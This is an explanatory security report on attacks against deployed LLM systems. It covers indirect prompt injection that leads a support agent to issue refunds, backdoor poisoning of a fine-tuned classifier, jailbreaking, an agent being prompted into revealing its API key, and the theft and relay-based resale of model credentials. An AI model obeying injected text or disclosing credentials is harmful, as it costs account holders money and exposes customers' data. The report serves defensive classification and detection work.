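# Stolen AI access for resale, prompt injection and model poisoning: who is harmed and how each is detected

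## How an LLM system is built, paid for and attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to text with text, code or actions. Few organisations build their own, and many rent one from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Their software sends text over the internet to a model the provider runs and gets an answer back, and they pay by the amount of text sent and received. People attack these systems in three main ways. Prompt injection manipulates what the model does through the text it reads. Poisoning corrupts the model or its training data. LLMjacking, as the security industry calls it, is taking over someone else's paid access to a model, to use or resell it.

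Suppose a company sells coffee machines online and runs a support assistant on its website. Customers type questions or send email, and a small model first sorts each message into faults, refunds or complaints. The company fine-tuned this model, meaning it trained an existing model further, on several years of its own support tickets. The assistant then passes the message to a much larger hosted model. To answer the customer, the assistant can open web pages, search the support mailbox, look up an order and issue a refund.

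*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to deployed systems, distinguishes chatbots, integrated applications and agents. In a plain chatbot, the user types directly to the model and controls everything the model receives. In an integrated application, other software turns the user's input into a query. In an agent, the model chooses among actions, such as calling a tool or querying a database, and works through a task in several steps. The coffee company's assistant is an agent, and its customers do not control everything the model receives, because some of the text comes from web pages and emails that other people wrote.

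### Where the models come from

Training sets a model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that determines its output. Developers of general-purpose models (foundation models) gather the training text mostly from public sources; Moia and colleagues list Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub. Training a foundation model costs so much that most developers instead fine-tune an existing one on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. They can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model a database to search when a question comes in. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, usually takes less computing than fine-tuning.

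The coffee company might once have paid a provider to fine-tune its sorter, but that option is becoming less available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there lost the option on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new jobs, although models they have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Microsoft extended the service for two older OpenAI models, but only for existing customers. A newcomer can instead download a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face and fine-tune the copy, as the coffee company did. Its sorter is therefore a model published by strangers and fine-tuned on customers' messages.

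Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. The model's weights don't change during inference, so a customer's message affects the reply without changing the model. The message can change the weights later if the company saves conversations and fine-tunes the model on them, which Moia and colleagues treat as an ordinary part of operating an LLM system.

### One question, from the chat box to the bill

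A customer writes to a company that her machine shows an error after descaling and asks whether the warranty covers it. The company's software assembles a text that starts with the company's standing instructions (be polite, never refund more than the purchase price), followed by a description of each tool the assistant may use and then her message. It sends this text to the LLM provider with an API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify whom to bill.

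*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider's server handles a request. The server checks that the credential is valid, finds the account it belongs to, and checks what that account may do and how much of its allowance is left. The model runs only after these checks. The server then returns the output and records the usage against the account. The paper describes people who sign in to a web application, where a session token serves as the key, but a program's API credentials also determine its permissions and allowance. Because these checks concern only the credential, they don't establish that the sender is the company it belongs to.

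The model's first output here is a request to open the help page for that error code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that every agent runs through: software calls the model with a list of available tools, executes any tool call the model returns, and includes the result in the next call. The company's software fetches the help page, adds it to everything it sent before, and calls the model again. The instructions, the question and the page now follow one another in a single text. Markers show which part came from whom, but the model processes all of it together and may follow a sentence in the page that reads like an instruction. The second output is the answer the customer sees.

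The provider measures all this in tokens, short pieces of text that are often only part of a word. An average web page comes to about 2,500 of them by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*, though newer Claude models (Claude is Anthropic's family of models) cut the same text into roughly 30 percent more tokens than older ones did. Input and output have separate rates. Claude Opus 5.5, a model one step below Anthropic's best, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. With plausible sizes for the other pieces, the warranty question costs just under four cents:

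| Call to the model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool descriptions and question | 2,500 | 100 | $0.012 |
| All of the above, the model's tool request and the web page | 5,100 | 300 | $0.026 |
| Both calls | 7,600 | 400 | $0.038 |

Nearly everything the company pays for is text that its software added to the customer's question, and the software sends much of that text twice. At 2,000 such questions a day, the bill is about $2,300 a month. Caching, a discount for input that the provider has recently processed and kept, could cut that to perhaps $1,200.

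The choice of model affects the price more than any of this. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and a hundred times as much for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the company's strongest generally available model. A credential's value to a thief therefore depends heavily on which models it can run.

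The request also leaves a record, and its level of detail depends on settings. The coffee company could buy the same Claude model through Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, a Bedrock log entry can hold the time, the account, the region, the model, the identity that made the call, the token counts, and the input and output text. This log is off until the customer turns it on, and even then it omits calls made through some of Bedrock's entry points. A customer who never turned it on still has the bill and AWS's general audit log of calls, but neither includes what anyone asked the model.

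### Credentials and limits

An API key for Bedrock is a bearer token, so the server accepts it from anyone who presents it. AWS's *API keys* describes two kinds. A short-term key lasts at most 12 hours and carries the permissions of the identity that created it. A long-term key works until an expiry date the customer chooses, and AWS recommends it only for trying things out. A thief can run up charges on a long-term key until it expires or someone notices and deletes it, whereas a stolen short-term key is useless by the next day.

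The key belongs to a cloud identity, an account or machine credential whose attached policies list what it may do. A Bedrock key gives access to Bedrock, while the general credentials that AWS issues for an identity give access to anything its policies permit, which may include models, storage, servers and other services. If the web server that hosts the coffee company's shop has an identity with broad policies, someone who breaks into that server may be able to run expensive models from it, even if the server has nothing to do with the assistant.

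Quotas limit the damage, though the limits are often high. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a cap on monthly spending and a limit on requests and tokens per minute, both of which rise with a customer's usage tier. The monthly cap is $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. The coffee company spends $1,200 to $2,300 a month, which is just over Build's cap, so it moves to Scale, where it could spend about a hundred times what it needs. On Scale, Opus 5.5 accepts up to 10 million uncached input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute. That much use costs $80 a minute, so a thief with the company's key could reach the cap in about 42 hours. Anthropic would then pause the account until the first of the next month, or until it agreed to a higher limit, and the company's support assistant would stop working too. The company can avoid most of this by setting a lower spending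 limit in its account settings.

Cloud quotas limit speed, and they too can be generous. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026) announced a default of 5 million tokens a minute in the government regions of its cloud, the same as in its commercial regions. AWS also sets a daily quota, but its *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* explains that the default is the per-minute figure multiplied by the minutes in a day. That is 7.2 billion tokens, so the daily quota never stops anyone who stays within the per-minute limit. At Anthropic's list price for that model, $3 per million input tokens, a day of input at full speed costs $21,600 for one model in one region. AWS may give new accounts lower quotas.

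### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can tamper with the text the coffee company's models read, tamper with the data and files used to make those models, or steal the credentials that give access to them at the company's expense.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page, so the person who asked the question may be innocent. Here an attacker could put it in an email to the support address, or on a spare-parts site that the assistant opens, to get the assistant to refund an order or send out another customer's details. Xie and colleagues note that an agent executes a tampered tool call, and that the harm then depends on what its tools can reach. The same is true of a call prompted by injected text. If the assistant could only read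 help pages, the likely result would be a wrong answer, but it can also issue refunds.

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Model poisoning means altering a model itself, or publishing an altered one for others to download. Either can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The sorter is open to both because of where its base file and tickets came from. An attacker who sent the company enough well-chosen messages before it collected those tickets might get the sorter to file anything containing a particular phrase as a refund. The company has to rely on the provider to guard the large hosted model's training data.

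Stolen access means using a model through someone else's credentials or systems without their consent. The thief obtains the company's API key, or a cloud identity that can run models, and sends requests unrelated to coffee machines. Some thieves resell the access through a relay, a server that forwards customers' requests to the provider using credentials that its operator holds. Many lawful services work the same way, using accounts they pay for themselves.

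People who inject prompts or poison models want the model to misbehave, while thieves want it to work normally because they or their customers want what the company is paying for: good answers, delivered quickly and without errors. These attacks therefore leave evidence in different places. A refund obtained by prompt injection uses about as much inference as a legitimate one, a few cents' worth, and the call is made with the company's own key. The bill looks ordinary, and the evidence is in the conversation and the refund records. When a thief has the key, the assistant's answers are as good as before, at least until the account hits a limit, but the number of tokens changes, and perhaps the models and regions in use.

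The way an attacker gets in does not always show what they want. Hou and colleagues cite a report by the web-hosting company Vercel about Chipotlai Max, a project that turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's public customer-support chatbot into a backend for coding assistants. Like people who steal access, its users wanted a working model at someone else's expense.

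## Deciding which kind of threat an attack is

A company has to know which kind of attack it faces because the remedies have little in common. Replacing an API key can shut out a thief who holds the old one, but it does nothing about a hostile email in the support mailbox, which calls for a filter on incoming email. Researchers recognised the three threats years apart, and the published lists of AI threats fit some of them much better than others.

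### How the list of threats grew

Poisoning is much older than LLMs. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed that an attacker who adds chosen examples to the training data can make a support vector machine, a common type of classifier at the time, make more errors. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg built a backdoor into a street sign classifier, which classified ordinary signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign.

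Prompt injection became possible only with models that take instructions in plain language. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, added entries to *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in the same order. It added poisoned training data in May 2021 and prompt injection in October 2023. MITRE can add an entry long after an attack first appears.

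The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. It noted that discussion of attacks on LLM systems had mostly concerned prompt abuse and altered training data, whereas the thieves it had observed meant to sell access to other criminals and leave the account owner with the bill. Sysdig sells tools that detect such theft, so it had a reason to announce a new category, but MITRE adopted it too. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry in ATT&CK, its older, general catalogue of attacks on computer systems, has listed LLMjacking since September 2024 or soon after. ATLAS, MITRE's AI catalogue, did not add an entry on services that resell model access until March 2026.

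### How three frameworks file the threats

Besides ATLAS, security teams can use a ranked list and a taxonomy. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on LLMs, and released the current edition in August (OWASP, 2026). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks that exploit the way machine-learning systems learn from data.

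| Framework | Prompt injection | Poisoning | Stolen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, Top 10, August 2026 | First of ten | Data and model poisoning, fifth | No category of its own; unbounded consumption, sixth, comes closest |
| MITRE, ATLAS, July 2026 | One entry with direct, indirect and triggered forms | Separate entries for poisoned training data, altered models and the publishing of either | Several entries, one of them on resale |
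| Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025 | Direct and indirect attacks, under several attacker aims | Data poisoning and model poisoning | Outside the scope |

OWASP's ranking reflects practitioners' worries as well as actual incidents. Incident records count for 25 percent of the ranking in the new edition, according to the security firm Citadelo, and the community's vote counts for more. Prompt injection can therefore rank first with relatively few recorded incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. The categories also overlap. If the coffee company's downloaded sorter had a backdoor, the case would fit data and model poisoning as well as supply chain risks, which SC Media lists one place higher.

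Unbounded consumption, up from tenth place in 2025, is about runaway use. Invicti, another security vendor, says the new version centers on cost asymmetry, meaning that a request can cost the sender little and the victim a lot. That covers a flood of questions to the coffee company's chat box. It doesn't fit the theft of the company's key well, because the thief sends requests from another computer without going through the application. The loss shows up as consumption, but a limit inside the application would not have stopped it. The ten category names also don't cover the people who buy the access.

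ATLAS can describe much more, because it breaks an incident into steps. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jacking*, a copy of MITRE's case study of the Sysdig incident, has seven steps that use six techniques. MITRE also revises its catalogue faster than the other two bodies do. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported a move to monthly releases, after a project that developed, updated or expanded more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

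MITRE covers the resale of stolen access in AI Service Proxies, an entry from March 2026, which explains that criminals hijack accounts and resell access to them through proxy services. *AI Model Inference API Access* sounds closer to the subject, but it concerns an attacker who reaches a model through "legitimate access" and uses it to study the model or prepare an attack. MITRE files AI Service Proxies under infrastructure that attackers acquire, so the buyer it describes is someone preparing an attack, such as a phishing campaign. The entry doesn't cover a student who buys cheap access from a relay without knowing that the account belongs to someone else, though the student's money pays for the theft.

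Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's aim: to disrupt the service, make it produce what the attacker chooses, extract private information, or get around restrictions on its use. Cisco, which employs one of the co-authors, explains that the previous edition dealt mainly with predictive AI (models that forecast or classify) and that the aim of getting around restrictions was introduced with generative AI. One technique can serve several aims, so prompt injection appears under all four.

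The taxonomy also lists what an attacker may control: some of the training data, the model itself, the documents and web pages the model reads, or just the queries sent to it. It leaves out stolen credentials because it covers attacks on the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning, which a thief who asks ordinary questions on someone else's account does not exploit. The thief may use up the quota and shut the owner out, but the taxonomy defines disruption as something the attacker seeks, and here it is a side effect.

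### Three questions for sorting an attack

A company that finds a strange refund or bill doesn't yet know what the attacker wanted. Three questions it can answer itself help it identify the kind of threat: what did the attacker need, what did the attack change, and who is billed or hurt?

| Threat | What the attacker needed | What changed | Who is billed or hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A way to get text in front of the model | One run, or each run that includes the text | The user, or the company whose agent acted |
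| Poisoning | A place in the training data or the model's files | The model itself | Whoever relies on the model |
| Stolen access | A credential, or a system that holds one | Nothing in the model | The account holder |

The access an attacker needed is often the easiest thing to establish, since a company can list who could write to its mailbox, contribute to its training data or read its keys. Vassilev and colleagues' list of things an attacker may control works well for this purpose once credentials are added.

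The question of what changed is harder, partly because the terms are misleading. MITRE uses the name RAG Poisoning for planting documents in a database that a model searches when it answers (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation). This doesn't change the model's weights, so under the three questions it counts as prompt injection if the document contains instructions. If the document contains only false information, it isn't prompt injection, but the fix is still to find the document and delete it. Deleting a poisoned training example isn't enough by itself, because the trained model can keep the behaviour. So if the coffee company removes a suspicious page and the assistant's odd behaviour stops, the page was probably the cause. If the sorter keeps misfiling messages after the company has cleaned its tickets, it needs retraining or replacing.

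A technique that MITRE added in July 2026 looks like the reverse. Some model files include a template that arranges the instructions and the user's question into the text the model receives. An attacker can add hidden instructions to the template without changing the weights. Every run then behaves as if someone had injected a prompt, but an inspection of the incoming messages would find nothing. This technique belongs with poisoned models because the attacker has to alter a model file and the company has to replace it. "The model itself" in the table therefore has to mean everything in the download.

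It is worth asking who is billed or hurt even when the other two answers seem clear. The people who ran coding assistants through Chipotle's support chatbot needed no credential, only a public chat box, and changed at most the runs they started. That looks like prompt injection or plain misuse, but Chipotle paid for the inference, as it would have if they had used a stolen key. A case like this can belong to more than one category. Defenders can use what the attacker needed to find the gap to close, here the chat box, and use the bill to measure the loss. Some incidents also contain two attacks, as when injected text gets an agent to reveal an API key, and each attack then needs its own answers.

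### Borderline cases

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its developer built it to refuse. A paying user who does this needs only their own messages, changes only their own conversation and pays for it. Jailbreaking works the same way as direct prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a type of direct prompting attack, while MITRE lists it separately. No user has been deceived and no account holder has lost money. It harms the developer, whose restrictions have failed, and anyone the output is used against. For the coffee company, a jailbreak matters when a customer does it to the support assistant, because the company then pays for the answer and the answer appears under the company's name.

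MITRE's entry also includes people who remove a downloaded model's refusals by changing its weights. Someone who does this to a private copy isn't attacking anyone who relies on the model. It becomes model poisoning if they publish the altered copy as the original.

Free-trial abuse is close to stolen access. Someone opens account after account to collect the free credit that a provider offers new customers. The provider issued the credentials, but it agreed to only one trial per customer. The model doesn't change, and the provider bears the cost. No other customer is charged, so the coffee company can ignore this threat. ATLAS has entries for opening accounts and for using free computing resources, but it describes both only as preparation for another attack, not as a loss to the provider.

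Licensed resale isn't an attack, because the relay's operator pays for the accounts it uses. A relay that runs on stolen keys can look identical to the customer, who sends a request and gets the same model's answer. The provider can investigate how the operator got access, but the customer usually can't. If an operator pays its bills but the provider's terms forbid resale, the dispute is about a contract. If any relay alters the replies that pass through it, as Xie and colleagues warned that relays can, it has changed the customer's run, which is a separate problem regardless of who paid for the access.

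The table has no row for copying a model by querying it. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes the method: the attacker sends many queries, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The attacker can do this from an account they pay for, and the original model doesn't change. The harm falls on the developer, which now has a rival built from its own work. This is theft of the model itself, whereas LLMjacking is theft of its use. The two can happen together, since MITRE's entry on proxy services lists large-scale copying among their uses. The coffee company's stolen key could therefore be one of many in a campaign against Anthropic. The company would revoke the key as it would after any other theft, but Anthropic would have to find the rest of the campaign.

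Deliberate bill inflation looks like stolen access on the invoice, but the motive differs. In MITRE's *Cost Harvesting*, the attacker runs up the victim's costs to hurt the victim, whereas someone who hijacks resources wants to use them. The attacker may not need a credential. A script that sent 100,000 warranty questions a day to the coffee company's public assistant, at just under four cents each, would cost the company about $3,800 a day. Injected text can also send an agent into long loops of pointless tool calls, and an altered model can include useless operations that make each answer more expensive to compute. Because several kinds of attack can inflate a bill, a company should classify each case by what the attacker needed to carry it out. The content of the requests helps distinguish bill inflation from theft, because people who buy stolen access ask for things they want.

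A company with an unexplained bill has some reason to suspect stolen access before a deliberate attempt to run up its costs. MITRE labels each technique by how well established it is. Proxy services that resell access have the highest label, "Realized", which means attackers have used the technique in real incidents. Cost harvesting, which includes deliberately inflating a victim's bill, has the lowest, "Feasible", which means researchers have shown it is possible. But the labels don't measure how often either happens, and a victim of bill inflation may never learn that it was deliberate.

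### Is stolen access an AI threat at all?

LLMjacking is arguably ordinary credential theft under a new name. Someone leaves a key exposed, a thief finds it, and the owner gets a bill, as has happened with cloud servers for years. To prevent the attack it found, Sysdig recommends fixing vulnerable software, keeping credentials out of plain text and giving each account the fewest permissions it needs, none of which is specific to language models. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue puts LLMjacking beside the hijacking of email and text-message services to send spam. *Resource Hijacking*, from AWS's own catalogue of attacks, gives abuse of the company's hosted models a separate entry but numbers it as a form of the same general technique. A stolen key also falls outside the scope of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

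However, an attack's similarity to an older one is a weak reason to leave it off the list. Vassilev and colleagues trace prompt injection to the fact that LLMs receive data and instructions in the same channel, and they compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, which is decades old. Prompt injection is still treated as an AI threat. The division between general and AI catalogues is also changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October release of ATT&CK added techniques focused on AI.

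A better reply is that it matters what was stolen. A thief who takes over a server to mine cryptocurrency gets computing power, while one who takes over a model account gets a capability whose use the provider tries to control, and can sell it to people the provider would turn away. MITRE notes that proxy services spread their customers' traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to detect and block. The difference is one of degree, since a hijacked email account also gives a spammer something valuable, the owner's good reputation with spam filters. Still, stealing model access can cause harm beyond the account owner's bill.

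The practical reason to treat stolen access separately is what happens after the theft. Sysdig lists ways to prevent the attack, while MITRE considers this type of attack hard to prevent because it abuses features that are supposed to work. They can both be right, because Sysdig's measures protect the credential, and once a thief has it, the requests are valid and the service works as intended. The owner then has to notice those requests, and the signs MITRE suggests include bursts of LLM queries from regions or identities that the owner doesn't normally use.

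So the objection applies to prevention but not to detection. At the coffee company, whoever manages passwords and server permissions can protect the API key with the same methods. But that person may never look at token counts, and the people who check the assistant's answers will find nothing wrong. Someone has to be responsible for monitoring which models are run with the company's credentials, and how much.

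## How stolen access is turned into money

A stolen API key becomes worthless as soon as its owner replaces it, and one thief can rarely use all the inference it allows. Selling the access deals with both problems, because customers can use up an account in hours and a seller with many accounts can keep those customers after losing one.

Sysdig saw signs of resale in the attack behind its first report on LLMjacking, published in May 2024. Some attempts to run models with the stolen cloud credentials came from a program that identified itself as OAI Reverse Proxy. According to malware.news' *LLMjacking*, a repost of Sysdig's report, this open-source program lets someone manage many model accounts from one place without exposing their credentials. Its use suggested resale but did not prove it, since one person with several stolen accounts would also find it useful.

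By September, attackers were also trying to switch on models that an account did not already have. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put a victim's possible loss at over $100,000 a day, nearly three times the earlier estimate. Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026), also for Sysdig, reported that the trade had become a commercial market in which a buyer needs no technical skill. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, have since published a much fuller account, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), which draws on break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

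### Where the access comes from

Developers accidentally publish some keys in their code on GitHub, where thieves search for them. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, which summarises Google's findings, describes a group that collected keys this way. More often the intruders got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a GitHub access token or the key of a service account (an account that a program uses), and then searched code and databases for more. One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, also ran a fake sign-up page for a community of LLM users. Visitors pasted in data that contained an active access token, which let the group in without a password or a second login step.

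Other keys are stored by companies that host software for their customers. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Wiz of at least 14 platforms for building and running AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. The intruders targeted environment variables, the settings where these platforms store customers' passwords and keys. Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group. If the coffee company ran its assistant on such a platform, it could lose its key without making a mistake.

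Malware supplies a third kind of credential, the session token that keeps a person logged in. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026), who works for the login-management company Okta, analysed data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data appeared on a Telegram channel on 2 August. Kirk found thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI providers, and dozens of working API keys in plain text. Anyone who replays such a token can skip the login page. The number of model accounts is lower than the number of tokens suggests, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for many services. SecurityBrief, citing Google's research, reports that some of this malware now also copies the configuration files of coding assistants, which may contain API keys.

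Attackers sometimes get an API key by prompting an AI agent to reveal it. One attacker did this after finding an exposed control panel for an agent at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the attacker used the key for about three weeks and that METR valued the credits at about $600,000.

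### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Thieves don't need a credential when a company leaves its own model server open to the internet. Pillar Security set up honeypots, decoy servers that look vulnerable, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a supply chain with three roles. Bots scanned the internet for open model servers. Machines connected to a website, silver.inc, then tested which models the servers offered and how good the answers were. The website sold access to models from more than 30 providers. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

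Some of the 35,000 sessions came from outside this operation. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate group looking for servers that connect models to tools and data, apparently to get further into company networks. The scanning bots are also less closely linked to silver.inc than the term "supply chain" suggests. Silver.inc's tests followed public scanning by two to eight hours on average, and Cohen and Fogel accept that its operators may have read published scan results.

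A honeypot also can't show where the access on sale came from. An open server usually runs a downloadable model, so it can't supply the models that only Anthropic or OpenAI offer unless it also holds a key for them. A shop that sells models from 30 providers probably had other sources of access. Pillar has good evidence of how quickly strangers find and test an open server, but less evidence of how much of the shop's business depended on such servers.

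### Testing a credential and getting more out of it

A stolen key may no longer work, or may work only for a cheap model, so someone tests it before anyone buys it. Kirk found vendors advertising stolen session tokens together with software that checks whether they still work. Infobae reports that Wiz traced two keys from theft to mass use. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone sent a single query from a home internet address that tried the keys of several organisations at once.

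One key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz takes to be checks that it was still valid. Starting on the fourth day, it was used to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's Bedrock service in 30 hours, and about 90 percent of them succeeded. The other key had restrictions on it and took seven days to appear in what looked like a reseller's pool. A single address then used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of which succeeded. The same version of the same program had examined both keys beforehand, which could mean that one supplier handled both or only that the program is popular.

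Both owners had several days between the first test of the stolen key and its heavy use. These two cases suggest that the thief who tests a key is often not the person who later uses it heavily, but they are too few to show how long the gap usually is.

A cloud identity is worth more than a single key because it may let the thief change the account. In several incidents Mandiant described, the victim's AI services were off when the attackers broke in, and the attackers switched them on. A company that has never used a hosted model can therefore be billed for one. The coffee company's web server has broad permissions that might let an attacker switch on AI services in the same way.

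TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on what some intruders did after gaining access. One attacker, UNC6993, tried to create more API keys and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another signed victims up for pay-as-you-go agreements and chose the premium models. This attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits, and watched the victim's billing page to track the charges.

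### How a relay pools the accounts

Suppose the coffee company's key reaches a reseller. A student pays the reseller, who issues her a separate key. She enters it into her coding assistant along with the address of the reseller's relay. When she asks for code, her request goes to the relay, which checks her key, picks the coffee company's key from its pool and forwards the request to Anthropic. Because that key is valid, Anthropic's server runs the model and charges the coffee company. The relay records how many tokens she used and passes the answer back. She never sees the coffee company's key, and the relay may use somebody else's key for her next request.

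Her assistant needs no changes if the relay accepts requests in the format a well-known provider uses, as relays commonly do. Hou and colleagues began their study of projects that repackage free AI services with 76 examples, 71 of which accepted requests in OpenAI's format.

The software is easy to get. According to TechRadar, attackers used open-source gateways, along with relays of their own, to pool stolen credentials, meter customers' use and hide where requests came from. Secure Blink's *Google discovers AI engineered zero day exploit bypassing security stacks* names two publicly available tools, Claude-Relay-Service and CLI-Proxy-API, that groups linked to China used to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Finding such a program on a server doesn't prove theft, since a company might install a gateway to let its departments share one account. Attackers also target gateways. In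 one of Google's cases, an intruder exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a common gateway, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

Google calls the services that collect and resell stolen access LLM Mixers, and reports that the people who run them divide the work with the people who break into companies. In one investigation, it watched two separate groups cooperate. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* also describes a group called UNC6780 that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. But the work isn't always divided, since silver.inc seems to have both tested and sold access.

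Some relays run on machines the seller doesn't own. One attacker set up publicly reachable relays inside a victim's cloud and offered several companies' models under the invented name D1337-KAIROS. Another registered a domain that resembled one of the victim's internal addresses and used it to pass the company's access to a resale service, newapi.pro. The resemblance was presumably meant to make the traffic look familiar at a glance.

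### Selling access and replacing what victims revoke

Jet Night is the best-documented of the Mixers. Its customers pay about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the leading models. Someone who supplied it with stolen API keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim faced nearly $1 million in charges. The service has announced several outages on its Telegram channel. Google thinks these probably happened because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys.

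Sellers plan for stolen access being cut off. Some promise "guaranteed access", meaning a free replacement if the provider blocks the account a customer bought, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article. *Cloud service hijacking*, by the security company Red Canary, explains that others route customers through several hijacked accounts so that service continues when one stops working. Replacing its key ends the coffee company's losses, but the reseller loses only one source of the access it sells.

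A business that replaces accounts for free needs a steady supply of them, and cheap credential theft makes the replacements affordable. Google found a server for organising and checking stolen credentials that held more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) also describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and run a credential-theft campaign in less than six hours, capturing thousands of credentials.

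Sellers' discounts vary widely:

| Seller or market | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| silver.inc, winter 2025 to 2026 | 40 to 60 percent below retail | Cohen and Fogel |
| Jet Night, 2026 | About $60 a month, against $100 to $250 for a comparable lawful plan | Help Net Security |
| Sellers that Okta investigated, 2026 | Sometimes 70 to 90 percent below standard subscriptions | Kirk |
| Underground markets that Google watches, 2026 | Up to 97 percent off | LB.ua |

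These are advertised prices, and the 97 percent figure is the extreme of its range. The prices also cover different products. Some sellers offer a whole account with its login, while others offer access through a relay, where customers depend on the operator each time they use it.

Google saw more buyers and sellers of whole AI accounts during 2026, and the average advertised price more than doubled. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence team told journalists that corporate accounts sell for good money on criminal forums and private ones for very little, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy*. This fits how providers set spending limits, which are usually far higher for established business accounts.

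Kasada, which sells protection against automated abuse, reports a much sharper rise. It says average daily sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal marketplaces it monitors rose from six to 3,845 in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed flat. The direction agrees with Google's, but the 640-fold rise is less significant than it seems because it starts from almost nothing, and a few large sellers joining the monitored sites could account for much of it.

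### Cheap access that nobody stole from an account holder

A low price doesn't show that a seller uses stolen keys, because resellers also have other sources of access. Poison Claude, a service that Okta investigated, advertises that it runs on the $100 bonus credits AWS gives to new accounts. A configuration error by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. If each of them used $200 worth of inference a month, which is a guess, the service would need about 1,800 new accounts every month. Another seller, Ecomagent.in, attributes its prices to credits for start-ups. Google offers start-ups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic offers up to $100,000.

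Opening accounts in such numbers requires automation. At an AI video company that offered free trials, Okta logged over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in one month from only 251 internet addresses, an average of more than 400 per address. Kirk doesn't say how many succeeded, so the figure doesn't show how much free inference anyone obtained.

Other people build on free services without paying or signing up for credits. Hou and colleagues studied software that turns the free access in a web chat or coding tool into an API that other programs can call. They found 513 such projects on GitHub and traced 1,588 routes from those APIs to 64 AI services. More than half of the projects used the web chat of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. Ninety-three percent of the repositories date from 2026. On 304 routes, the software could choose or rotate between accounts, so someone with many free accounts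 could combine their allowances.

Hou and colleagues had an AI coding agent trace most of the routes through the source code. They then checked all 510 projects it had selected and found only three mistakes, so the count of projects is reliable, but it isn't a count of sellers. Half the projects had at most one star, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them, and the ten most popular had 89 percent of the projects' stars, so many are probably one person's experiment. The clearest connection to resale comes from one project, ds2api, whose maintainer warned in April 2026 that operators were registering DeepSeek accounts in bulk and using the software to relay requests for others.

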